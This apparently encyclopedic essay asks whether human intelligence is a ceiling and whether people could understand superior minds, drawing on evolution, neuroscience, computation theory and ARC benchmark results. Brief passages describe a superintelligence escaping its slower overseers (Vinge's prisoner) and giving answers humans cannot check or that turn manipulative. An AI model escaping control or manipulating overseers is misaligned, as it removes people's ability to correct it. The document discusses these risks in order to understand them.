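# Is Human Intelligence a Ceiling? Whether Minds Can Surpass Ours, and Whether We Could Understand Them

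## The two claims and what they mean

No other animal reasons as well as a human being. For about a century, scientists and philosophers have asked whether humans are just the best reasoners to have evolved so far, or whether no mind could be much better. The question draws on philosophy, evolutionary biology, psychology and the theory of computation. It became practical when engineers built machines that beat people at particular tasks, and some engineers set out to build a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains.

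The dispute is about two claims. The *ceiling claim* is that no possible mind could achieve much more than humans can. The *incomprehension claim* is that a superior mind would understand things that no human could understand. People often conflate the two, for instance when they say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants, but each claim needs its own argument.

### Where the question came from

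The best-known wording of the worry about comprehension comes from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who suspected in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927) that the universe is "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can ...". He led up to this with a fable about thinking barnacles. A barnacle is fixed to its rock and counts as real only what its arms can touch. It calls anything it sees farther away a vision. Some mathematical barnacles work out that a third number, which they call distance, predicts when a vision will turn into something solid. They calculate with distance successfully, though no barnacle can imagine a space that contains it. Haldane thought man is "only a little freer than a barnacle", because human thought is limited to the kinds that helped our ancestors survive.

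Haldane called this a suspicion and did not try to prove it. The superior minds appear in the next essay of the same book, which is written as a broadcast to infants on Venus forty million years from now. Haldane explains that he has translated it very freely, since many of our descendants' elementary ideas will be beyond our grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees similarly suggests, in an essay that Brewminate republished, that we may be unable to understand concepts crucial to physics, just as a monkey cannot understand Darwinism, and that these concepts may have to wait for a post-human intelligence.

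The classic case against a ceiling comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good believed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined it as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

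Good's definition covers what a machine can achieve and leaves open whether people could understand it. He declined to guess what principles later machines would devise. Yet he also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition assumes people could understand what it told them.

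### Four positions

A mind that outperformed every human at everything might still make discoveries we could understand, because it might only work faster, or might find proofs that people could read once they had them. A truth that no human could understand might also be beyond every other mind. Even a mind with ideas foreign to ours need not be superior. Haldane imagined a creature that senses vibrations across seventy octaves and analyses them as our ears analyse a chord. It could distinguish any two chemical substances directly, but it would have to work out the shape of a stone by long deduction.

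François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. In March 2026 posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which barely matters past some point. He grants that smart individuals fall a little short of the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages through tools.

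David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, expects minds that are faster than ours but able to compute the same things. In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch replied that only speed and memory limit what a brain can compute, and that people can add more of both.

A mind with the same range as ours but greater speed could still be formidable. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called this "weak superhumanity" and asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner of masters who think a million times more slowly. Three weeks of their time would give the prisoner some 57,000 years to plan an escape. "Strong superhumanity", by contrast, would involve a difference in kind that more time and storage for the weaker mind would not remove. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous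 speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years.

Someone could also hold that a superior mind would have better ideas than ours, not just more time to think, but that people could still understand those ideas. Committed holders of this view are harder to find. The nearest in the early literature is the engineer Eric Drexler. According to Vinge, Drexler expected superhuman intelligences but argued that people could confine the devices, examine their results and use them safely. This leaves open how much of the reasoning anyone would follow.

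The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes the most pessimistic view. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that for certain decisions of a superintelligence, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Complete understanding of a fully accurate explanation is a very high standard. One of his examples is a network that scores loan applicants on a hundred features but reports only the top one or two as its reasons, which makes the explanation inaccurate. He also points out that people cannot explain how they recognise a face. Incomplete explanation is therefore common well below superintelligence, and the incomprehension claim also requires that the superior mind grasp something we could not.

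| Position | Could another mind achieve much more? | Could humans understand what it understands? | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are near the top | Not through greater intelligence alone | Largely, since little lies above us | Chollet |
| Faster minds share our range | Yes, through speed and memory | Yes, given the same speed and memory | Deutsch |
| Superior minds surpass us and we can follow | Yes | Yes, at least far enough to check and use the results | Drexler, in part |
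| Superior minds surpass us and we cannot follow | Yes | Not all of it | Yampolskiy |

### What a ceiling could limit

A ceiling might limit the range of ideas a mind can ever reach, how efficiently it learns, or how much it gets done. Deutsch's argument is about range, while Chollet's is about efficiency. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) proposes measuring efficiency directly, by testing how well a system infers rules and picks up new skills in unfamiliar surroundings. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to get more done, above all in designing other machines.

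A limit on one of these need not limit the others. Even if human learners already extract nearly all the information in their experience, a machine that learns no better could still run in a million copies. Noahpinion cautions against reading too much into Chollet's bound for this reason, since the birth rate fixes the supply of human minds, while a company that wants more machine minds can build another data centre. The ceiling claim concerns achievement, so evidence about range or efficiency supports it only if nothing else can compensate for a limit on either.

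"Much more" is also hard to measure on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that AI will probably be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and will sometimes mix superhuman insight with errors few people would make. Such a mind could belong in one row of the table for mathematics and in another for politics.

### Turing machines and universality

Deutsch's position rests on an idea from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. For a given state and symbol, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. A machine that adds one to a row of strokes needs only two rules: it moves right whenever it reads a stroke, and when it reaches a blank it writes a stroke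 and stops. With longer lists of rules, a machine can multiply, sort names or play chess.

Turing then showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. Someone writes another machine's rules on the tape in code, and the universal machine reads and follows them. *Computational universality* is the ability to run any program, given enough time and memory. An ordinary laptop has it if its owner can keep adding storage. So does a patient clerk with a pencil and an endless supply of paper, who looks up each rule and follows it. But the clerk may not know what the program is for, so anyone who argues from universality to understanding has to explain how the ability to run a program leads to understanding it.

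The words "given enough time and memory" matter a great deal. Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10³⁰ routes, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to try them all. Cleverer methods solve thirty cities quickly, but for long enough lists the known exact methods can also take too long. Such a problem is solvable *in principle*, meaning with unlimited time and memory, but may not be solvable *in practice*, meaning within a lifetime and a real budget.

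Yampolskiy builds on this contrast. He allows that people may count as Turing machines in theory, but says that in practice they belong to a weaker class. A machine with a fixed, finite memory cannot always tell whether a formula's brackets balance, because deep enough nesting will exceed its capacity to count. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, and Yampolskiy argues that a machine that held a trillion would seem unlimited to a person. He concedes that the machine's memory would also be finite, so this barrier is a practical one. He also offers arguments, including one from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that he intends to hold in principle.

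Seven items is the limit for an *unaided* human, a person using only the brain. An *aided* human also has writing, instruments, computers and other people. An essay in The Conversation illustrates the difference with ultraviolet light, which nobody can see but instruments can translate into something visible. Paper similarly extends memory, and computer models let scientists study the climate, whose interlocking processes no one could hold in mind at once. Even in 1993, Vinge guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

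Deutsch is considering what humans could understand in principle with aids, while Yampolskiy is mostly considering what unaided humans can understand in practice, so they could both be right about a good deal. Their remaining disagreement depends partly on what counts as an aid. Deutsch allows people to adopt whatever technology makes the other mind fast, including additions to the brain. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so freely. Even if someone could, it is not obvious that the enhanced thinker would still count as the human who was supposed to do the understanding.

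### Four grades of understanding

"Understanding" a result can mean discovering it, following its explanation, checking that it is true, or using it. In quantum mechanics, the physics of matter on the scale of atoms, a person can do some of these without the others. Hydrogen gas glows in a few sharp colours, and the theory predicts their wavelengths.

A schoolchild uses quantum mechanics, in a thin sense, whenever she picks up a phone, because engineers relied on the theory to design its chips. With a hydrogen lamp and a grating that spreads out its light, she can also check that the red line appears at the wavelength her teacher gave her. She cannot follow the derivation of that wavelength, but a graduate student can follow each step and then apply the same method to other atoms. He would almost certainly not have discovered the theory himself. A few physicists did, and Haldane was writing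 while they were still developing it. He remarks that Heisenberg, Born and Dirac were busy clearing away the last traces of common sense from Schrödinger's picture of the atom.

Yet the physicist Richard Feynman, quoted in the essay in The Conversation, said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". He meant that nobody finds the theory intuitively reasonable, a sense of understanding that all four grades leave out. The essay criticizes philosophers such as Colin McGinn, who believe in *cognitive closure* (a mind's built-in inability to ever reach the true theory of something), for switching between the claim that we could never find the theory and the claim that we could find it but not make sense of it. Intuition is an unreliable guide here anyway. The philosopher Robert McCauley, also quoted in the essay, observes that a moving Earth once offended common sense as badly as quantum mechanics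 does now.

The third position in the table depends partly on how much more intelligence it takes to discover an idea than to follow it. Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one, though he thinks both could require more than the cleverest human has. Chollet suggests a smaller gap, saying that to really understand a concept you have to "invent" it yourself in some capacity (recorded in Willison, 2025). If so, a superior mind could not simply pass its ideas on. But a student who works through well-chosen exercises reinvents a theory far more easily than its discoverers invented it.

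People can also use knowledge that they don't understand. Noahpinion proposes that some regularities, which it calls "cloud laws", are too diffuse for any person to grasp or pass on, although a machine can exploit them. Its main example is human language, which AI systems now produce fluently although nobody can state the rules they use. If there are many such laws, people could benefit from a superior mind's knowledge, and test it by its results, without ever following the explanation. The strong form of the incomprehension claim is that no human, however well aided, could follow the explanation.

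If the ceiling claim is true, Good's intelligence explosion would stop early, and the remaining danger from superintelligence would come from the machines' speed and numbers. If the incomprehension claim is true, human oversight would be weaker because, as Yampolskiy warns, people who accept answers without explanations cannot tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative. Good's safeguard, a machine docile enough to tell us how to control it, would then fail as soon as its instructions became too hard to follow or check.

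## Whether evolution has already reached the best design

One argument for the ceiling claim is that evolution has had a very long time to improve brains. Animals have had neurons for more than half a billion years, and natural selection has favoured those whose brains served them better. Perhaps humans now have about the best brain there can be. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, asked "Why can't we be at the maximum?" in a passage quoted in the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. The post objects that Kelly offers no positive evidence that we are. Natural selection might supply some, in an argument like this:

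1. Intelligence helps animals survive and reproduce.
2. Natural selection had millions of years in which to increase it.
3. Selection over that long a time brings a useful trait close to the best achievable.
4. So the human brain is close to the best achievable.

The first premise is true only if the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks. An animal that thinks better but starves sooner leaves fewer descendants, so selection doesn't always favour extra intelligence. The third premise is ambiguous, because the best brain that a foraging ape could grow and feed may be much worse than the best mind anyone could build. To know how much worse, we need to know what has limited brains.

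### What a better brain would cost

A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of that energy, or about 20 watts. In newborns its share is 65%, according to Douglas Fox's *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011). A bigger brain would need more food, and it would also have to get through the birth canal. Upright walking favours a narrow pelvis, and a baby's head already barely fits through it.

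Fox asked what would happen if evolution solved the birth problem. A larger brain can hold more neurons, but in most mammals the neurons also get larger and sit farther apart. The axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, then have to be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%. On those figures, an axon would need to be about four times as wide to carry a signal twice as far in the same time.

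Large brains partly avoid this problem. Their axons are thicker, though not enough to make up for the delay, and their neurons form tightly connected clusters with few long connections between them. Even so, signals take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's, and wiring takes up a larger share of bigger brains. A cow is no cleverer than a mouse, though its brain is more than 100 times as large.

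The alternative is to make the parts smaller, but small axons are noisy. A neuron sends a signal by opening ion channels, tiny valves in its membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat makes these channels open and shut at random. A thick axon has so many channels that the errors average out. But in a very thin one, a single channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to open them.

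Researchers can hardly record from axons this thin, so Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated them. They sent an identical stimulus down a model axon 60 times and compared the outputs. In a squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), about one stray signal appeared per second. The timing of the real signals also became less precise as they travelled, and after two millimetres the signals had lost about a quarter of their information. The same kinds of error appeared in a model of rodent cortex, but axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

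How close real brains are to the limit on axon width depends on whether the limit is where stray signals begin or where communication breaks down. Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, an entry in a database of biological measurements, says stray signals begin at a critical width of 0.15 micrometres in a mammalian cortical axon. Faisal and Laughlin put the width at which communication breaks down at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The axons that connect neighbouring cortical neurons average about 0.3 micrometres, so they could shrink somewhat. Halving their width would save three quarters of their volume but slow their signals by about 30%.

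Shrinking the rest of the cell causes a similar problem. In *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, simulated compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired spontaneously more than ten times a second. They also had too little room for the mitochondria needed to power that firing.

Laughlin doubts that these limits together impose a hard ceiling on brain function. He expects diminishing returns, with each further increase in the resources devoted to the brain improving it less. Chollet similarly compares intelligence to a ball that is already nearly round, though he is describing intelligence in general, not just brains.

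Primates are a problem for the third premise. Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that most cortical neurons are hardly larger in primates with bigger brains. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and roughly twice as many neurons, but a similar doubling of brain mass among rodents adds only 60% more neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Rodents have been under selection as long as primates have, but they did not evolve this denser packing. Someone who knew only rodents could have used the optimality argument to conclude that their way of packing neurons was close to the best achievable.

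The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth points out that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals all use the same basic circuit arrangement for vision, smell, navigation and the memory of events. According to Scientific American, this suggests that the design may have little room left for improvement. But all these animals build their circuits out of neurons, which they inherited from distant common ancestors. Heinrich Reichert, a developmental neurobiologist quoted in the same article, compares evolution's position to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. If the animals arrived at similar circuits separately, those circuits are probably a good way to use neurons, but something other than neurons might still work better.

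### Why a gain in one ability can cost another

Psychologists who study drugs meant to improve memory or focus have asked why we don't already have better memory or focus, since a small chemical change might seem able to provide it without a bigger brain. They answer that more of a mental ability is often not better.

Suppose a forager is picking berries, and each bush gets harder to pick as it empties. After *t* minutes at a bush she has 100(1 − *e*^(−0.6*t*)) berries, and it takes her five minutes to walk to the next one, so her overall rate is that number divided by *t* + 5. She averages 7.5 berries a minute if she leaves after one minute, 10.4 if she stays for three, and only 6.7 if she stays for ten and strips the bush almost bare. A drug that kept her attention fixed on each bush would leave her with fewer berries. The same calculation applies to anyone deciding when to give up on an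 approach to a problem or stop gathering information.

Drug trials show a similar pattern. Stimulants such as amphetamines and modafinil tend to help people with weaker abilities, but they often do nothing for strong performers or make them worse. In one amphetamine trial, low scorers on a word-association test improved while high scorers declined, as we would expect if the high scorers were already near the top of the curve.

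Improving one ability can also make a different one worse. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because every change of expression made a face look different to him. Working memory, the small store of items a person can hold and relate to each other at once, helps with many kinds of reasoning. Yet people with a large working memory often miss their own name when someone says it in a nearby conversation.

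When selection has found the best balance between two abilities, a further gain in one will cause a larger loss in the other. This follows from the definition of a best balance. It applies to small changes in a brain with fixed resources, so it doesn't show what a brain with twice the resources would do. The gains and losses are also measured in descendants, which may not be what the owner of the brain cares about.

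The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes further, arguing that improving one skill will generally impair others, so no mind could be much better than ours at everything. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that human mental abilities are mostly correlated. Someone who does well on one kind of test usually does well on others, and people like Shereshevskii are rare. This is a good objection to the idea that trade-offs dominate, though it doesn't prove that trade-offs don't exist. Rich people tend to have both bigger houses and bigger cars, yet every household that spends more on its house has less left for its car. Similarly, some people may have brains that are in better condition overall and still face the same trade-offs.

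### Why we have not already evolved to be smarter

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (2008) consider which attempts to enhance human beings are likely to work. They propose putting an "evolutionary optimality challenge" to each one: if this change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? When nobody can answer, they advise caution, because the change probably has an unnoticed drawback. They describe three kinds of good answer.

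The first is that the trade-offs have changed. For most of human history, a treatment that made a baby's brain grow slightly more before birth would have taken calories the mother could not spare, and the larger head could have killed them both. Where food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans, these problems mostly disappear. They explain why the larger brain did not evolve, but give us no reason to expect the treatment to backfire now. It might still have side effects, and the gain might be modest, since brain size and cognitive ability correlate at only about 0.33 in humans.

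The second kind of answer is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, while people also want other things. Bostrom and Sandberg use mathematical ability as an example. Greater ability might reduce the number of children someone has, perhaps because the person spends time on mathematics that others spend looking for a partner. They note that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. Someone who values mathematics could accept having fewer children and still count the change as an improvement. So even if selection had perfected the brain, it might have perfected it for something other than thinking. (Some philosophers draw a different conclusion, that brains evolved for the savannah cannot grasp deep truths.) Selection can also make brains smaller when more thinking doesn't help an animal reproduce. Bats that hunt in uncluttered spaces, where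 they have less to work out, have relatively small brains.

The third kind of answer is that evolution could not reach the better design. The human appendix is probably an example. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery the infection often killed young people, so we would probably have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection than a larger one. Selection works through small steps, and each step towards losing the appendix would have raised the risk of infection, so we still have it. A surgeon can remove the whole organ at once. Biologists call this a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though some large change would make them better.

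Other designs are out of reach for chemical reasons. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and exert only weak forces. An animal might have benefited from silicon chips wired into its brain, but no sequence of mutations was likely to produce them.

Evolution can also lack the time to improve a design, which bears on the second premise. In an example from Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that increases fitness by 0.1% and starts out in one gene copy in 10,000 needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to reach half the population. With a 10% advantage, it needs only 92 generations. People have had writing for about 5,500 years, or around 220 generations. A mutation that increased its carriers' fitness by 0.1% by making them better readers would have become only about a quarter more common in that time, even if everyone had been reading from the start. Selection has therefore had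 hardly any time to adapt brains to algebra, whatever it has done for older activities such as hunting or gossip.

### Whether selection stopped

A different argument is that group life limits intelligence. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), the writer James Miles proposes two ceilings. He expects cleverer mammals to live in smaller groups, because clever animals are better at cheating each other and small groups leave fewer opportunities to cheat. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while the cleverer chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. But advanced thought needs large groups in which people can divide up work and pass on what they learn. Miles thinks this conflict keeps intelligence low everywhere in nature except where a species makes an extremely rare leap into language and culture, as humans did.

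The second ceiling applies after the leap, when culture replaces kinship in holding groups together. Miles argues that natural selection then has nothing left to act on, so intelligence stays at the level it had reached, both for us and for any aliens who made the same leap. He concludes that aliens might have far more advanced technology than we do, but could not be far more intelligent.

The weakest step in Miles's argument is the claim that culture ends selection. Dairy farming is part of culture, and it caused selection. As Bostrom and Sandberg point out, the ability to digest milk as an adult has spread over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years in populations that kept cattle. Selection for intelligence might have weakened or reversed since culture began, but culture alone doesn't guarantee that, so Miles would need evidence of it.

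Miles's argument also undermines the four-premise argument. If selection for intelligence stopped when culture took over, it stopped because the way groups held together had changed, regardless of whether intelligence could still improve. Human intelligence would then be the level at which a species first becomes able to build a civilisation, and we would have no particular reason to expect that to be the highest level possible. Miles's conclusion also applies only to minds that evolve. Engineers can keep improving a machine without waiting for natural selection to favour the changes.

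People differ a good deal in mental ability, and twin and family studies attribute a substantial part of the difference to genes. This is further evidence that selection has not finished, because we might expect little inherited difference to be left if it had brought everyone to a peak. Inherited differences may persist because selection is too weak to remove them. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a review of many species which found that selection holding a trait at its peak is often fairly weak. The differences may also persist because new mutations keep arising, or because different genes do best in different surroundings.

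All of these explanations are compatible with the average brain being close to a local optimum. But some people think much better than average on about the same 20 watts, so the human body can support much more intelligence than the average person has. We can't determine by surveying living people how much better a mind could be than the best of them.

### Which limits apply only to brains

Natural selection may well have brought human brains fairly close to the best that neurons can do in a body like ours. But human intelligence would be a ceiling only if the limits on brains applied to every possible mind, and most of those limits don't. A computer doesn't have to pass through a birth canal or gather its own food. Its designers can choose its materials, throw out a bad design and start again.

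Some of the limits apply to machines as well as brains. Scientific American notes that engineers also have to balance information, noise and energy in computer chips, and that very small transistors become unpredictable too. Every computer gives off heat, and no signal can travel faster than light. A machine that searches for answers must decide when to stop, just as the forager must decide when to leave a bush. Still, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that a machine could escape many of the trade-offs between abilities by switching ways of thinking on and off to suit the task. People have little control of that kind. For example, someone whose excellent memory interfered with their creativity could not temporarily weaken that memory.

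Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, compared the brain with a data centre and gave figures for how different their physical limits are. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is his term for a machine that can do at least the kinds of thinking that people typically can.) He called the brain "a mobile processor" in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*.

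| | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signals per second on one channel | 100 | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Speed of a signal | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

When asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit, Legg said "absolutely not". The table is strong evidence that physics allows far more computing power than a skull can hold, but much weaker evidence about how intelligent a machine with that power would be.

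The advantages partly cancel out, because signals have farther to travel in a larger machine. A brain is about 15 centimetres across, so a signal at Legg's speed crosses it in five milliseconds. Light crosses a 300-metre data centre in one microsecond, which is 5,000 times faster, well short of the ten-million-fold difference in signal speed. The signalling rates are not quite comparable either, since a neuron combines inputs from thousands of other neurons before it fires, while a transistor only switches on or off.

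More hardware also doesn't produce more intelligence by itself, as the cow and the mouse show. Although AI systems were already running in data centres, Legg said in the same interview that they were still poor at learning new skills over long periods and unreliable when reasoning about pictures. He expected researchers to fix both weaknesses within a few years, partly with more data and partly with new algorithms. He based his prediction of superintelligence on people's growing understanding of how to build intelligent systems as well as on the hardware.

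For some problems, even an enormous increase in speed helps little. In the travelling salesman problem, a computer ten million times faster than another could try every route through only 34 cities in the time the slower one needs for 30. In Google DeepMind's interview, Legg also allowed that computational complexity might keep even a superintelligence from being much better than humans at certain things.

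## Whether greater intelligence would achieve much more

Some arguments for the ceiling claim apply to machines as much as to brains. Chollet argues that there is a best possible way to learn from experience, and that people with tools already come close to it. Other writers expect diminishing returns. They accept that minds could become more intelligent, but think the extra intelligence would achieve little, because experiments take time, some systems are unpredictable, and some tasks have a best answer that people have already found.

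### Intelligence as a rate of learning

We usually call a chess champion intelligent because she plays well. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, looks at how little she needed in order to learn. He defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills, at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty. Each task contributes roughly this much to the total:

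skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the final test differs from the practice. It is 0 if the simplest method that worked in practice also works in the test. Experience includes only information that is relevant and still new to the learner, so a slow learner who needs to see something ten times uses more experience than a fast learner who needs to see it once. Suppose two students with prior knowledge of 0.1 both reach a skill of 1 at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. A student who needs 0.5 units of experience scores 1, while one who needs 5 units scores about 0.12, although both end up equally good at the task.

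Chollet divides by knowledge and experience because developers can "buy" skill with them. He describes a program that stores every situation it meets along with the right response, then copies the response from the most similar stored situation. With unlimited practice data, it could master any video game while barely generalising. A real example is OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. In The Decoder's *francois chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

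OpenAI Five learned very inefficiently but still beat the top Dota 2 players. A machine like this can achieve more than people when it can get enough practice, so a bound on learning efficiency limits achievement only where experience is scarce.

### The best possible learner

Such a bound might exist because no learner can get more information out of the evidence than it contains. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 73% of the time and you want to estimate that figure. After 100 flips, a good estimate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. If you know nothing else about the coin, greater intelligence won't reduce that error much. You need more flips, and 10,000 would bring the typical error below half a point.

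Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would be dangerous, also uses coins in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. Laplace's rule is a simple formula for predicting the next flip. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails the probability is about two thirds. For an ordinary bent coin, a cleverer method could hardly improve on this rule, and Chollet thinks people are in the same situation.

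But suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails for sixteen flips, starting with heads. Laplace's rule still gives heads a probability of one half, while any person would guess heads next. The rule is nearly perfect for bent coins, so someone who tested it only on those would never find out that it is useless for problems like this one. People could similarly be unable to solve some class of problems and not know it, because they have only tested themselves on others.

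A much more general learner is possible in theory. Solomonoff induction starts with every computer program that could be producing the data and gives each one a weight that halves for every extra bit in its length, so simple explanations count for more. It discards programs that contradict the data and predicts what comes next from the combined weight of the rest. Suppose a 100-bit program is producing a sequence of bits, and the learner always predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight. The true program is never eliminated, and it started with a share of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the learner can make at most about 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

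No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell takes Solomonoff induction to be the optimum that Chollet had in mind, although Chollet's posts don't name one. If that is the optimum, people fall far short of it. A short program can generate coin flips that look random to everyone who ever studies them, yet a Solomonoff learner would soon predict them almost perfectly.

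This comparison may be unfair, since no physically possible mind could match that learner either. Chollet could reply that people are close to the best any real mind could do with limited computing power. That bound would be more relevant, but his posts don't include an estimate of it or of how far below it people are.

Any such bound also depends on which problems we include. All problem-solving methods perform equally well when we average over every possible problem, a result called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Suppose you have watched a coin land heads twice. If every sequence of three flips is equally likely, then heads-heads-heads is as likely as heads-heads-tails, so no way of guessing the third flip is right more than half the time. To do better, you have to assume that some sequences are more likely than others. A learner with the right assumptions for our world would do badly in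 a world where those assumptions were false.

In 2017 Chollet cited this theorem as proof that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom MIRI quotes, called the theorem trivial. Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. If a coin has landed heads a million times in a row, it will probably land heads again. One learner can therefore be more general than another across the problems our world presents. By 2019 Chollet had accepted that practically relevant problems are not spread evenly over all possible ones, but he still thought human intelligence was highly specialised.

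He had good evidence for this. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. They can fit flat shapes together well, solid shapes less well, and four-dimensional shapes practically not at all. More recently, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) also questioned whether human intelligence is truly general. Yann LeCun, a co-author, disagreed with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on this point.

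The specialisation of human intelligence counts against the claim that it is a ceiling. Towell suggests that the ball may be round only in the dimensions that evolution tested. Chollet wrote in his 2019 paper that there was "no a priori reason to assume human cognitive efficiency is an upper bound", and that people might build systems with more efficiency or a wider range. His 2026 posts are more pessimistic, but the claim in them needs support that his 2019 definition of intelligence doesn't provide.

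Chollet also says people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as speed and memory, from external tools. This is partly true, since a mathematician with a computer can multiply ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads. Towell objects that a notebook stores information without enlarging working memory, so it may not help someone see a pattern involving hundreds of variables at once.

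### What the ARC tests measure

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure learning efficiency. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a post recorded by Willison, Chollet called it the most basic possible test of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 requires combining several concepts, and ARC-AGI-3 places the test-taker in an unfamiliar interactive environment.

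People used to do far better than machines on these tests. Towell accepts that humans are close to optimal in learning efficiency, partly because people scored about 85% on the original test while AI systems scored much lower. When ARC-AGI-2 was new, The Decoder reported scores of 0% for GPT-4.5 and Llama 4, and 1% to 2% for OpenAI's o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the month of Chollet's posts. People could solve all of its environments, and the best AI score was 0.5%.

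This advantage did not last. In July 2026 the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported that the model, made by the AI company Anthropic, scored 97.5% on the original test and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. In September *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the foundation, reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% under the standard setup. It scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it can refer to while working.

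A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't by itself show that a machine learns as efficiently as a person. The score doesn't account for how much the model had already learned from similar puzzles, and by Chollet's definition, more prior learning means lower efficiency for the same score. A score can also depend heavily on the software engineers build around a model, as Astra's 37-point gain from different software shows. For a fair comparison, Chollet recommends giving people and machines similar prior knowledge and then measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same skill level.

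These tests can't establish the ceiling either. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, so the test can't distinguish a slightly better learner from a vastly better one if both solve everything. Chollet noticed a similar limitation in human intelligence tests, which leave out tasks that no human can do. A test of the ceiling claim would have to include problems that people can't learn to solve.

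### When extra intelligence stops helping

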